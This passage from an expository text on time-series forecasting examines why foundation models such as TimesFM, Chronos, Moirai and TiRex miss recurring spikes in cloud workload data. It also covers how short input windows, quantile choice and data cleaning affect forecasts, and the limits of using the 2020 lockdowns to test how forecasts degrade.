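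In one example, a series has a large spike that recurs in its daily cycle. Both simple baselines predicted the next spike. TimesFM, Chronos and Mamba4Cast missed the daily pattern altogether, TTM captured its general shape without the spike, and Moirai also missed the spike. VisionTS produced a weakened copy of the pattern. A model that treats every spike as an outlier would also miss recurring spikes like this one, leaving the operator with too few servers when the requests arrived.

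In another example, Moirai's forecast was reasonable, became erratic when the input window moved forward one step, and was reasonable again after one more step. Each step drops the oldest reading and adds a new one, so a small change in the input was enough to make the forecast erratic. Moving the window could change the contents of every patch in Moirai's input, which might explain the instability. The example does not test this explanation, and it comes from one series.

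The short window put the foundation models at a disadvantage. A daily cycle has 288 readings, so 520 readings cover only 1.8 days. About a fifth of the times of day appear once in the window and the rest twice. A daily spike that appears only once looks exactly like an outlier. The seasonal-naive rule avoids this problem because Toner and colleagues gave it the length of the cycle, and the linear model avoids it because it had learned from data outside the window.

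They also selected active series and left out highly random ones, which favours a rule that copies the last day. The models are also old now. *CLOUDADV* (2026), for example, applies the newer Chronos-2 to cloud data without further training. The results in the table are therefore weak evidence of how current models would perform with a longer history.

The data also contain a less visible fault. Toner and colleagues filled missing values with zeros before summing the data into five-minute totals. If only some values in an interval were missing, the total was too low but not zero, so a later check for zeros would not find it. These errors could be in both the input and the values used for scoring.

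A longer window does not solve the problem for every model. *TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) plots forecasts from four foundation models on a GIFT-Eval benchmark series with short, regular spikes. The plotted history is about 2,000 steps long and contains many spikes. The TiRex model predicted the coming spikes, while TimesFM 2.0, TabPFN-TS and Chronos-Bolt smoothed them away. TiRex's developers chose this example, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

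TiRex's training may have helped. Auer and colleagues added artificial spikes at regular intervals to 5% of the training samples, and a model has to continue those spikes to forecast the samples well. This gives it practice in recognising repetition, but not in ignoring a single false spike. TiRex also differs from the other three models in its architecture and the rest of its training, so this example cannot show why it succeeded.

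### When smoothing a spike is rational

A model can score better on standard error measures by leaving out a real spike when the spike's timing is uncertain. Suppose a spike of height 10 will last one step and is equally likely to occur at any of five steps. A flat forecast has a total absolute error of 10. A forecast that places the spike at one of the five steps has no error one time in five. Otherwise its error is 20, with 10 at the false spike and 10 at the real one. Its expected error is therefore 16, compared with 10 for the flat forecast.

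Under absolute error, predicting the full spike at a given step reduces the expected error only if a spike there is more likely than not. A median forecast will therefore omit a spike that is certain to come but hard to time. An upper quantile can still include it. For example, if the chance of a spike at some step is 30%, a correct 80% quantile includes the spike. A cloud operator for whom a shortage costs much more than idle servers should plan with that quantile rather than the median.

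In the TiRex example, the spikes were regular enough for one model to predict them, so uncertainty about their timing does not fully explain why the other models failed. Such uncertainty may explain similar failures on less regular series.

The same issue arises when an operator cleans the data before forecasting. Suppose a backup job causes a one-hour spike at 2 a.m. every night. A filter that compares each reading with the neighbouring hours would remove every spike. The median of the 2 a.m. readings from the last seven nights would keep the spike and still reject a one-off false reading. But if the job ran weekly, that median would discard the spike too, so the filter has to cover several repetitions of the longest cycle that matters.

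### What recorded events leave uncertain

Nobody can observe what French electricity demand would have been in April 2020 without a lockdown, so researchers compare the lockdown with another period, and the result depends on how they make the comparison. The percentage error of the ARIMA model tested by Obst and colleagues rose from 4.10% before the lockdown to 5.44% in its first month, but its root mean squared error fell slightly, from 3,341 to 3,248 MW. The two measures differ partly because demand is lower in spring than in winter, so an error of the same size is a larger percentage of demand.

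The GAM's error rose by a factor of 3.5 in percentage terms and 2.7 in megawatts. Neither factor is a degradation ratio like that from a paired test, because the two periods differed in other ways besides the lockdown.

The study of Florida and New York compares forecast errors after the stay-at-home orders with errors from two earlier periods, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the lockdown. Errors were larger after the orders than in the same weeks of 2019. But they had also been much smaller in 2018 than in 2019, so they varied considerably without a pandemic. The study therefore also compares the lockdown with January 2020, which reduces the influence of long-term change but adds the difference between winter and spring.

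Other changes can also coincide with a disruption. Four French public holidays fell between 16 April and 7 June 2020, as many as in the much longer period before the lockdown. The GAM's formula has no term for holidays, so some of the error in those weeks may come from holidays rather than the lockdown. Zhao and colleagues also point out that researchers using observational tests cannot vary an event's severity to see how the error responds.

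The number of events is also small. The first month of the French lockdown contains almost 1,500 half-hourly readings, but they all belong to one event. A method that adapted well to that event might adapt badly to one that started gradually or raised demand. The researchers also designed some of their remedies after seeing what had happened. For instance, they added the Saturday model because the load curves had come to resemble those of Saturdays.

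The event may also have been in a foundation model's pretraining data. The French study avoids this problem because its training data ended before the pandemic, but a study of a model pretrained on public records from 2020 would not. Toner and colleagues state that none of their six models had trained on the Huawei data. Auer and colleagues found that 16 of GIFT-Eval's 97 test settings overlapped with TiRex's training data and excluded them from their main comparison. When the training data can't be checked, the safest test is an event that happened after the model's release, which leaves even fewer events to study.
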